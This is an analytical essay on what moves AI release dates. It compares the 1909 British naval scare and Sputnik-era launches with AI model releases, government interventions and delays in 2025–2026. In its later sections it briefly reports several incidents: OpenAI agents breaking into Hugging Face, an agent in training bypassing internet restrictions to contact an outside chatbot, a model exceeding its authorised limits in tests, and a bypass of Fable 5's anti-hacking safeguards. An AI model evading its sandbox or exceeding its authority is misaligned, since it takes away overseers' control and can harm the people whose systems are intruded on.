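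None of the questions in the table covers how voters would treat a leader who changed course. Researchers could test this with an experiment modelled on Tomz's. Some respondents would read about a president who promises to win the AI race and then orders a six-month pause, and others about a president who orders the same pause without having promised anything. In a third version, China could overtake the United States during the pause. Comparing the president's approval across the versions would separate the penalty for breaking a promise from the penalty for losing, which opinion polls about AI don't do.

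Opinion might also change quickly after a highly visible defeat, such as a Chinese AI system shutting down an American bank. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, just 15% of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). But believing that China may be ahead is very different from seeing such a defeat happen.

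DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is the closest these polls come to such a shock. Two months later, Change Research still found majority support for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. RAND points out that many Americans responded to DeepSeek by downloading it, making its app the most popular in both Apple's and Google's stores. This is weak evidence of how Americans would react to a worse defeat, because a free chatbot harmed few of its users and neither survey had a matching one from before the release. Pew's 2026 questions could provide a baseline for the next shock. If Pew repeated them within days of a real Chinese breakthrough, a jump in the 43% who care a lot about leading would show that Americans were alarmed, but a fall in the 63% who think AI is advancing too quickly would be much better evidence that they wanted their own developers to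 hurry.

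## Earlier races in which public pressure moved a date

In Britain in 1909 and the United States in 1957, people suddenly came to believe that a foreign rival had pulled ahead, a kind of shock that AI polling has not yet captured. Each government already had a technical programme with dates attached, so the plan before the outcry can be compared with what happened afterwards. The Soviet Union's second satellite, also launched in 1957, is a useful comparison because its deadline was set by a leader who did not have to answer to voters.

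### Britain's naval scare of 1909

Dreadnoughts were the largest and most modern battleships of their day. British governments followed a "two-power standard", which required the Royal Navy to have more modern battleships and battle cruisers than the next two naval powers combined. In the autumn of 1908, the Admiralty, which ran the navy, learned that Germany had promised contracts for two such ships about six months ahead of its published programme. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have no more than 13 by the spring of 1912, when Britain would have 18. Now it feared Germany would have 17, or even 21.

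In *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, the historian Seligmann used the Admiralty's files to trace the source of these fears. In October, Britain's naval attaché in Berlin confirmed a newspaper report of the early orders. In February 1909, Trevor Dawson, who ran shipbuilding at the arms company Vickers, went to inspect German shipyards for the Admiralty. The yard in Danzig refused to let him in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw workers building the keel of a battleship whose contract wasn't due until April.

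Ministers had been arguing about such reports for months. David Lloyd George, who ran the Treasury, and Winston Churchill wanted to build four new dreadnoughts, while the Admiralty wanted six and later eight. On January 15 the admirals on its board signed a statement that the German acceleration was real and let it be known that they would all resign if ministers ignored them.

Most of this happened before the main public outcry. On March 16 Reginald McKenna, the navy minister, told the House of Commons that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts in 1911 instead of nine. According to a cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, his speech shook many MPs who had meant to vote against a larger navy. McKenna also admitted that Britain no longer knew how fast Germany was building, as The Spectator (1909) reported. The government had therefore given the public much of its reason for alarm.

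His plan already allowed for eight ships. Work on four would begin in July and November 1909, and the government "might" order four more towards the end of the financial year, to be ready by April 1912 if necessary. The Spectator reported a rumour that this was a compromise within the cabinet. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, a page critical of the arms trade, credits an opposition MP, George Wyndham, with the slogan that followed, "We want eight, and we won't wait."

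People who used the slogan wanted eight ships without delay. Opposition leaders wanted work on the second four to start at once, but Papers Past's *How Many Ships?* gives the government's starting date as April 1910. According to another cable in Papers Past, the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, would promise even that date only if Germany kept up its accelerated shipbuilding. Britain built all eight, but the builders did not start the second four until April and May 1910.

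Before the government agreed to eight ships, McKenna and his admirals had raised their own demand from six to eight, and McKenna was prepared to resign over it. Churchill later joked that the Admiralty had asked for six and the economisers had offered four, and "we finally compromised on eight" (quoted by the International Churchill Society, 2017). The joke leaves out the Admiralty's revised demand, so it sounds as if the public got more ships than the navy had wanted. Seligmann concludes that ministers gave way because they accepted, some of them grudgingly, that the Admiralty's information was reliable.

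### Whether the navy or the arms makers invented the scare

Lloyd George dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip", and some historians have agreed with him. Nicholas Lambert has argued that the Admiralty before the First World War exploited public fear of Germany to get money. The contractor most often blamed is H. H. Mulliner, who managed a company that made naval guns. Arming All Sides points out that he repeated his warnings about German arms production to ministers ten days before the government published its plan, and treats his visit as decisive.

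Seligmann found that the Admiralty gave little weight to what Mulliner told it. When Mulliner wrote in 1906 about the growth of Krupp, Germany's main gunmaker, Captain Henry Jackson, the Controller of the Navy, noted that he wanted confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". The navy already knew about the expansion from its own attachés. Mulliner's angry letters to the newspapers, which made him famous, began only in August 1909, so they can't have started the outcry in March.

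The admirals also seem to have believed what they told ministers. One of them repeated the account in a private letter to a fellow officer, and the navy's internal handbooks still treated the early German orders as fact in 1913. McKenna had come to the Admiralty to cut spending, so he risked his reputation by asking for more ships. This evidence doesn't fully clear the arms makers, since Dawson's company also stood to gain from a bigger navy and the Admiralty trusted him because he had been a naval officer.

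The admirals were right about the orders but misread the reasons for them. At the end of March, Admiral Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval programme, admitted that he had promised the contracts early, but said he had done so to get a better price and that the Danzig yard had started early to avoid laying off workers. A departing British attaché had apparently given the Admiralty much the same explanation the previous August. Neither ship entered service early, and Germany had only ten dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The British had mistaken what was largely a business decision for a move in a race, and a government could easily make the same mistake about the release dates of foreign AI companies.

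Seligmann's documents establish that intelligence persuaded the admirals, who persuaded the cabinet. The voters' influence on the cabinet is an inference, most plausible for the second four ships. Tirpitz had told his parliament that he expected delivery on the normal date, and ministers under no public pressure might have used this as a reason to drop those ships. But the Admiralty didn't believe him, and further reports raised suspicion in May, so the cabinet might have built them even without public pressure.

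### Vanguard after Sputnik

Project Vanguard was the American plan to launch a small scientific satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran until the end of 1958. The Navy's research laboratory managed it with little money and no priority. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957, no complete Vanguard rocket had flown.

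Americans took a few days to become alarmed about Sputnik. NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3*, part of an official history of the project, quotes a Newsweek reporter in Boston who found "massive indifference" the day after the launch. Within a week, there was uproar almost everywhere. President Dwight Eisenhower denied that there was a space race and said Sputnik hadn't raised his worries about national security by "one iota". Members of Congress and state governors accused his administration of complacency and penny-pinching. A Senate subcommittee under Lyndon Johnson had opened an inquiry within hours of the launch.

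A few days after Sputnik, Vanguard's director, John Hagen, told Eisenhower that test vehicle TV-3, the first complete Vanguard rocket, was due to fly in December. It would carry a four-pound satellite, but its purpose was to test the rocket, and the team would regard reaching orbit as "a bonus". On October 9 the White House announced that the first satellite-carrying test vehicle was "planned to be launched in December". Newspapers took this accurate statement to mean that an American satellite would be in orbit by the end of the year, and Hagen's team felt it had to treat that interpretation as a command.

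Accounts disagree about what changed. Harford, in *Korolev's Triple Play*, writes that pressure from Sputnik moved the test up by several months. NASA's history doesn't support this, since it shows TV-3 scheduled for December before the White House said anything, and the White House dated the plan for small test satellites to May. Time's *Project Vanguard*, published soon after Sputnik, also describes an existing schedule, with small test satellites late in the year and the first full-sized one in the spring. The official date of TV-3 therefore probably didn't move.

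The pressure may still have stopped the date from slipping. Vanguard had planned to launch a full-sized satellite in late 1957, but that launch had already slipped to spring. Engineers also wanted more time for TV-3. The combustion chamber of its second-stage engine had to withstand about 150 seconds of firing in flight, and similar chambers had begun to leak after 240 to 364 seconds of total test firing. The team had found a protective coating but had no time to apply it before December, so they used an uncoated chamber that they had test-fired for just 50 seconds and hoped it would last.

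Thousands of people came to Florida to watch. The crew abandoned the first countdown on December 4 because of a frozen valve, high winds and their own exhaustion. On December 6 the rocket rose about four feet, sank back and exploded. The satellite landed clear of the fire and kept transmitting.

The evidence that the hurry caused the failure is weak. The fault was in the first stage, so the uncoated chamber had nothing to do with it. The company that built the rocket blamed low pressure in a fuel tank, while the company that built the engine blamed a loose fuel line, which workers may have loosened by using the lines as ladders. The project's technical director privately called the cause "indeterminate". An ordinary test might have failed in the same way, but the world was watching this one, and newspapers called it a national humiliation.

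SpaceNews says that Hagen "yielded to public and political pressure" in making TV-3 the official first launch. In the NASA history's account, he had less choice. Eisenhower asked for a briefing, a press office published the result, and newspapers treated a test as a promise. There is good evidence that this changed how the team worked, but it is an inference that TV-3 would have flown later without it. Nothing in the history suggests that Eisenhower asked for an earlier date.

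### The Army's rocket on the shelf

Sputnik had a much clearer effect on a different American launch. The Army's rocket team in Alabama, under General John Medaris and the engineer Wernher von Braun, had twice asked to prepare a satellite as a backup to Vanguard, and the Defense Department had refused both times. After a successful missile test in August 1957, Medaris stored his remaining rockets in the hope of using one for a satellite.

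The incoming defence secretary, Neil McElroy, happened to be visiting the team on the evening Sputnik was launched. Von Braun told him they could launch a satellite in 60 days, and Medaris corrected this to 90. On October 8, Eisenhower ordered the Army to prepare a backup, though the official directive took another month. Medaris had already told his engineers to begin, without authority to spend the money. They launched Explorer 1, the first American satellite, on January 31, 1958, 84 days after the Pentagon announced its permission.

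The Army had no permission to launch a satellite before Sputnik, so here an outside shock clearly produced a date, by leading the government to lift its own restriction. The Army had already spent several years developing the rocket for another purpose, and NASA's history warns against the popular belief that the team did all the work in three months.

It is less certain whether pressure from voters prompted Eisenhower's order. He gave it four days after Sputnik, when public alarm was still growing, and he later conceded that the Soviet launch was a political defeat. He may have foreseen the reaction at home or worried about American prestige abroad. Medaris and von Braun were in a hurry because they wanted to beat the Navy as well as the Russians. Vanguard scientists proposed combining the Navy's upper stage with the Army's rocket, which some of them thought could put up a satellite in as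 little as 30 days. The idea faded, apparently because the Army believed it would soon get permission to launch alone. Vanguard's technical director doubted that the combination would have saved any time, but the episode suggests that domestic rivalry can delay a launch as well as speed it up.

### A satellite for the anniversary

The Soviet Union launched the first Sputnik when it did because its engineers feared that the Americans would launch first. Sergei Korolev, the chief Soviet rocket designer, had planned to begin with a large scientific satellite, but its instruments kept falling behind schedule. His team quickly built a metal sphere with a radio transmitter instead, "with only one reason, to be first in space", as the engineer Georgy Grechko told Harford. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took little interest until he saw how the rest of the world reacted.

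Khrushchev then wanted another launch in time for November 7, the 40th anniversary of the Russian Revolution. No launch had been planned for that month, and Korolev had just sent many of his staff on holiday, so he had to call them back by telegram. Boris Chertok, one of Korolev's colleagues, recalled that "we only had one month to make a miracle happen" (The Moscow Times, *Space Race Started With a Cosmic Blunder*, 2017). The large satellite that Korolev had planned to launch first didn't reach orbit until May 1958.

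The engineers met the deadline by building as little as possible. They adapted a cabin used to fly dogs on research rockets, added a spare copy of the first Sputnik, and left both attached to the rocket so they could use its radio system. According to Grechko, Korolev told his workers there would be no special drawings or quality checks. Sputnik 2 went up on November 3, four days before the holiday, carrying a dog called Laika. She died from overheating within hours. Harford attributes the heat to the satellite's failure to separate from its rocket, but RussianSpaceWeb's *Decision to fly a dog on the second artificial satellite* explains that the designers left them attached on purpose. If the attachment caused the overheating, the deadline contributed to Laika's early death.

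Nobody seriously disputes that the anniversary set the date. The government's formal decision, on October 10 or 12, called for a launch on the eve of the holiday. How hard Khrushchev pushed is less clear. In Chertok's version, Khrushchev dropped a hint, Korolev warned that haste could end in disaster, and Khrushchev insisted. Khrushchev's son Sergei denied that his father had ever pressured designers to launch for holidays, and said he only asked whether a launch was possible and Korolev seized the chance. Korolev's fellow designers took up the plan with enthusiasm, and he reportedly called that month the happiest of his life. He also had his own reason to send up an animal, because he was already thinking about human spaceflight.

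Khrushchev's motive also has to be inferred. He mocked the Americans in his anniversary speech, which suggests he wanted to impress people abroad. He may also have wanted a success to show other party leaders, some of whom had tried to remove him that June. Either way, he got a launch within a month without any demand from the public. A release on a national holiday may therefore be good evidence that a leader wanted the release, but it isn't evidence of popular nationalism.

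### What is different about AI

The governments in these cases were paying for what they wanted. Private yards built many of Britain's battleships, but the navy decided how many to order and when. Khrushchev could turn to a state design bureau that depended on him. An AI developer has other customers, and its model may be ready long before or long after a politician wants it. The closest parallel is the Army's stored rocket. A developer whose staff already use an unreleased model could release it within weeks, as Medaris could launch his rocket. But usually the company itself is holding the model back, so a president's permission would make a difference only if the company were waiting for it.

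Politicians would also find it harder to say what they wanted. British voters in 1909 could count the eight battleships they were demanding, and anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik. AI has no single launch that settles who is ahead. Several companies release new models every few months, often to selected customers first. A leader who wanted an AI triumph for a national holiday might therefore get a demonstration or limited preview, while the general release date stayed the same. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice feature in 2024 before releasing it widely, though probably for commercial reasons.

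The consequences of rushing an AI release may also be less obvious than those of rushing a rocket launch. When TV-3 exploded on television, so many investors tried to sell shares in its builder, the Martin Company, that the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in them. A model with a serious fault can work well for most people for weeks before anyone finds the fault, and by then the politicians who wanted an early release have already taken credit for it.

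Finally, a developer can withdraw a model that it keeps on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The Vanguard team, by contrast, had to prepare another rocket, and Britain kept its eight battleships long after the fear that led it to build them proved exaggerated. Being able to withdraw a model makes it easier to give in to pressure for an early release, since the company can tell itself that it will fix or remove the model if something goes wrong. It also lets officials who missed the chance to delay a launch seek to reverse it. Neither effect applies to a model whose weights the developer has published, and withdrawing any model doesn't undo the harm that people have already done with it.

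## What moved American release dates in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, American officials made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 because they were worried about China and Russia. Fear of a foreign rival had the opposite effect in 1909 and 1957. Two weeks after the withdrawal, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model.

The five views predict different patterns. If voters push leaders to race, releases should come earlier in the weeks after a national alarm, and a president should resist anything that holds an American model back. If voters hold developers back, releases should come later after a frightening incident or as an election approaches. If companies and officials create the demand, decisions should change after lobbying, regardless of the polls. If companies time their releases against each other, release dates should follow competitors' launches.

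Fear of a rival state is harder to test as an explanation because it could make a release earlier or later. An official who fears China may want the world to start using American models quickly, or may want to keep those models away from Chinese spies. Almost any release date would fit, so the evidence has to come from what officials said and did.

A developer may also delay a model because its own tests find a problem, even without pressure from voters, officials or rivals. Such a delay should follow a bad test result or an incident, and end once the developer thinks it has fixed the problem.

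### OpenAI's promise after DeepSeek

On January 27, 2025, alarm about DeepSeek's R1 sent American technology shares down sharply, and Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry. Few American developers have said as plainly as OpenAI's Sam Altman that a Chinese success would change their release dates. Within about a day, he praised R1 on X, promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models and added that "we will pull up some releases", according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*.

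Altman didn't say which releases he meant. OpenAI's next model, a small reasoning model called o3-mini, came out on January 31. *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*, an article on the tech site BGR, traced its schedule just before the launch. OpenAI had unveiled the model in December and said it could be out by the end of January, once outside researchers had tested it. On January 17, Altman wrote that a final version was ready and would come out in about "a couple of weeks".

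On January 17, before the alarm began, OpenAI said the model would appear in two weeks, and it appeared on January 31. *Reasoning in High Gear* reports that OpenAI maintained it had kept to its original schedule. Companies often make such claims, but OpenAI's earlier posts support this one.

DeepSeek may have affected who could use o3-mini. R1 came out on January 20, and three days later Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini too. On January 26, he said that subscribers would get 100 queries a day. Both announcements are consistent with OpenAI responding to a free competitor. But they came before the market fell and before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek, so national alarm can't have prompted them.

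A few days after o3-mini, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI may well have brought this release forward, but there is no earlier planned date to compare it with. But in April 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's main model, GPT-5, by a few months, and it came out in August. The promise to hurry may have made OpenAI's staff work harder, but no published dates show that OpenAI brought any release forward because of R1.

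### The open-weight models of August 2025

DeepSeek had a clearer effect on what OpenAI decided to release. R1's weights were free to download, whereas OpenAI had not published the weights of a large language model since 2019. Within days of the market fall, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a new open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). At the end of March, he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model in the coming months.

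The administration's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, encouraged American companies to release open models. OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5. The timing alone does not show that the plan prompted the release.

The earlier schedule rules that out. OpenAI first intended to release the model in early summer. In June Altman postponed it to later in the summer, saying his researchers had found something unexpected that was worth the wait. On July 11 he wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch the following week but needed more time for safety tests. If OpenAI had launched that week, the model would have come out before the government's plan.

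Commercial reasons are enough to explain OpenAI's decision to publish open models, because developers were building products on free Chinese ones, and the safety tests explain the last delay. A company with contacts in Washington might have known what the plan would contain and waited for it so that its launch would look patriotic, and OpenAI did describe the models as a way for the world to build on American technology. But if OpenAI had waited for that reason, the safety tests would have been a pretext, and there is no evidence of that.

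### From 90 days of review to 30

In 2026 the government became involved in AI releases before it had any rules for doing so. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes press reports that the White House blocked Anthropic that spring from giving more companies access to its Mythos model. The White House did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which tests by OpenAI and the British government had found almost as capable at hacking. Officials were deciding case by case who could use a model, and the executive order that Trump postponed on May 21 was meant to replace those decisions with a procedure.

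The fight over that order is probably the best place to look for pressure from voters. The week Trump was due to sign it, more than 60 of his prominent supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, published a letter asking him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. The day after he postponed it, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block those that threatened national security.

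Trump's supporters therefore gave him good reasons to sign. Instead he listened to David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who all called him. Sacks reportedly said a voluntary review would work like a licence in practice, would slow releases and could become compulsory under a later president. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that develop advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they favoured the order, so the technology industry wasn't united against it.

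Trump signed a revised order 12 days later. It cut the review from 90 days to 30. The only other notable change that the lobbying firm BGR found in its comparison, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), was that the agencies in charge must also consult the commerce secretary. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their models, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*.

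Lobbying explains the shorter review well. The commerce secretary's new role looks like a compromise between Commerce and the intelligence agencies, which had been competing for control of testing. The letter from Trump's supporters may have helped keep the order from being dropped after the postponement, since it gave him a reason to sign something. But security officials had been pressing for an order since Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, and they might have got one without the letter.

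Voters would also find it hard to influence how the order works. According to its Federal Register text, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the procedure covers, using classified tests for hacking ability.

### The letter that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. It used the same underlying model as the more restricted Mythos 5, but had safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Anthropic had tested the safeguards with the government beforehand, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the launch (The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

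Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't separate Americans from foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. American customers therefore lost Fable 5 too, although Lutnick hadn't required that.

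Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he provided no evidence for this in the letter. The immediate cause seems to have been that Amazon reportedly told the administration about a way around the safeguards, which raised concern in the White House about Chinese access (RANE, 2026). Amazon builds AI models too, but it is unlikely to have sabotaged Fable 5 because it is also a major investor in Anthropic.

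Anthropic thought the danger was small. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it wrote that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, hardly anyone could release a new one.

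Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. They knew the subject well, but many worked for companies that would benefit from having the model back.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk, and that the department's AI testing centre was responsible for such assessments. He also confirmed that other departments had not given the letter the formal review they would have given an export licence application (S&P Global (2026)).

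If Anthropic's source and Kessler are both right, the government approved the model, changed its assessment within three days and acted before other departments could object. Public opinion can hardly have shifted that quickly, and none of the accounts mentions voters. Congress wasn't obviously demanding the action either, since members of both parties criticised the episode at the hearing or questioned how the bureau worked.

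A more plausible alternative is that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, but the security concern seems to have been genuine, even if the evidence for it was thin. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. This quarrel may have made officials quicker to believe the worst. But they also asked OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, to limit a similar model two weeks later, and they let Anthropic resume after a series of technical meetings.

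### Whether Commerce had the power

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A letter takes effect immediately, whereas an ordinary new rule would first go through public comment.

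Lutnick cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows Commerce to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

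Mayer Brown considers the way he used them new in several respects. Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Customers also use Fable 5 over the internet without receiving a copy, and Commerce had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote use isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce couldn't already do so.

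The second power fits the order especially poorly. As an essay for the Harvard Law Review points out, it concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but Lutnick used it to restrict nearly all foreigners. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

Lawfare was less critical and found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the government's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The legal merits have little effect on a release date, however. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and a developer that might win in court next year still can't sell its model in the meantime.

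Anthropic negotiated instead, and its technical staff met officials almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. Anthropic announced in a notice, reproduced by Willison (2026), that it would begin restoring access the next day. Fable 5 had been unavailable for almost 19 days.

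### A request that OpenAI could hardly refuse

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. On June 24, Altman told his staff that the government wanted a short list of trusted partners to get the model first, and that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

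*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick had also spoken to Altman and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

The limited preview began on June 26, with 20 partners getting access through Amazon's cloud service, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions while the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model. The general release came on July 9, which was 13 days after the preview began and close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for.

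The government's request probably doesn't account for all 13 days of delay. OpenAI wrote at the time that it had started with a limited preview because the government asked it to, and that it didn't want this to become normal. In the same announcement, it said it was releasing the model in phases partly because it was unsure how people might misuse it. OpenAI might therefore have held back some customers anyway, though presumably for less time and without showing officials the list.

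White House officials denied that they had held the model back. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", one official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This seems legally correct, since the executive order rules out using its framework to create a compulsory licence, and nobody sent OpenAI a letter like the one Anthropic received.

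But OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its best product overnight. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily. Under these conditions, a request can change a release date almost as reliably as an order, and officials can still say the company made the decision.

The timing was also awkward for OpenAI because the voluntary framework wasn't due until August 1. Trump had given his agencies 60 days from June 2 to design it. OpenAI said it accepted the limited preview partly because it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. By cooperating, it could hope to influence rules that would affect its next several releases.

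None of the reports connects the request with voters. Officials spoke about hacking, and the offices involved deal with security and technology. Voters could still have mattered if the president's political staff feared that the public would blame him when criminals used an American model to empty bank accounts. That fear wouldn't show up in a poll beforehand. It would probably appear in advice to the president, but no such advice has become public.

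### Sacks's objection

Sacks won the argument in May but lost it in June, and could only warn publicly that the restrictions departed from Trump's strategy for the AI race. Investors and executives made related complaints to Axios. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said that constant "leapfrogging" between developers had driven progress. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the government's role "hugely bearish" for investors, since a developer is worth less if officials can delay its most valuable product.

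The critics' best argument was that American officials can slow only American companies, not Chinese ones. Axios reported that two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems already matched the best American ones on cybersecurity. If those evaluations are right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners denied China's hackers very little. But estimates based on broader tests still put Chinese developers several months behind, and officials might not want to rely on two evaluations when the security of a power grid is at stake.

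Sacks's warning looks weaker when applied to the actual release dates. He estimates that the United States is six to nine months ahead of China. A 13-day delay would use up about 5% to 7% of that lead, or less if Chinese developers also lose time waiting for American models to copy. Repeated delays would use up more, and uncertainty about the next one might discourage investment. In making the warning, Sacks appealed to Trump's strategy rather than to voters.

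In May, officials wanted a general procedure with no particular model at stake, and three phone calls about China were apparently enough to stop them for 12 days. In June, they had a specific weakness in a specific model, and the same argument about China didn't stop them from acting. The argument about racing China seems to have been more effective against a rule than against a security warning. But these are only two decisions, and Sacks's criticism may have helped end the June restrictions sooner.

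### Astra and the model OpenAI kept back

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and also limited what most customers could do with it. On September 1, OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

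A developer under pressure both to keep America ahead and to hold back a dangerous model can therefore release the model on time but leave out the most dangerous part. People who want America to lead can cite the September launch, and people who fear the model can cite the restrictions. A release date is less useful as evidence when it doesn't show how much of the model came out that day.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release after internal tests showed that the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, and Reuters summarised that report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

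An incident a week earlier makes the stated reason more credible. On September 20 an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a wider pause in training, testing and using its most capable models with tools.

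Commercial rivalry, by contrast, gave OpenAI a reason to go ahead. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and OpenAI gave up a chance to answer it by holding back. But it also had self-interested reasons for doing so. Business customers are unlikely to want a model that exceeds its instructions, and another incident like the one involving Hugging Face could have been ruinous.

Politics may have contributed too. A senator had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, the Federal Trade Commission was looking into several AI developers, and an October launch would have fallen in the last weeks of the midterm campaign, when OpenAI might have wanted to avoid another scandal. But OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government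 Sites*, 2026). If the election had been the main concern, OpenAI could have postponed the launch by a few weeks and carried on training.

### The dates side by side

The table covers the releases from both years whose planned dates, or at least approximate ones, are known.

| Release | Planned date | Actual date | Who moved it | Stated reason | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | End of January 2025 | January 31, 2025 | Nobody | None | DeepSeek influenced the offer to free users, but not the date |
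| OpenAI's open-weight models | June, then mid-July 2025 | August 5, 2025 | OpenAI | New research, then safety tests | OpenAI waited for the federal plan |
| Claude Fable 5 | On sale from June 9, 2026 | Offline June 12; access returned from July 1 | Commerce Department | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | The administration's quarrel with Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6, general release | Apparently late June 2026 | July 9, 2026 | White House offices, by request | Hacking ability and the need for safeguards | OpenAI wanted a phased release anyway |
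| GPT-6 Astra, limited release | Some weeks earlier | September 3, 2026 | OpenAI | Extra safety work after the Hugging Face break-in | Fear of a letter like Anthropic's |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | Shelved in September | OpenAI | The model exceeded its authorised limits in tests | Investigations and the coming election |

Four of these releases came out late or not at all, and Fable 5 went offline after its launch. In the two cases where the government acted, officials gave security reasons, and there is no sign that they were responding to voters. OpenAI decided on the other delays itself. GPT-5.2 is the only release in these two years with good evidence that its date was moved up. OpenAI reportedly brought it forward in December 2025 because of Google.

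The table probably overstates how much more often releases are delayed than moved up. Companies have to explain a delay to waiting customers, but a company that cuts two weeks of testing to launch early has strong reasons not to disclose it. Pressure to race could have shortened several of these schedules before anyone outside the companies knew them.

### The argument over pacing

Each earlier delay concerned one company's model. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should control its speed. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the companies, developers would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate.

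Anthropic committed to the first step, whatever other companies did. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Competitors might well agree on this if each would prefer to wait but can't trust the others to do the same, as in the preemption game. The evaluators might find a reason to delay a particular model, but only the second step would keep one company from launching early while another waits.

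Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His example suggests that a developer will sometimes wait without an agreement, but it doesn't show that one would wait if a close rival were about to take its customers.

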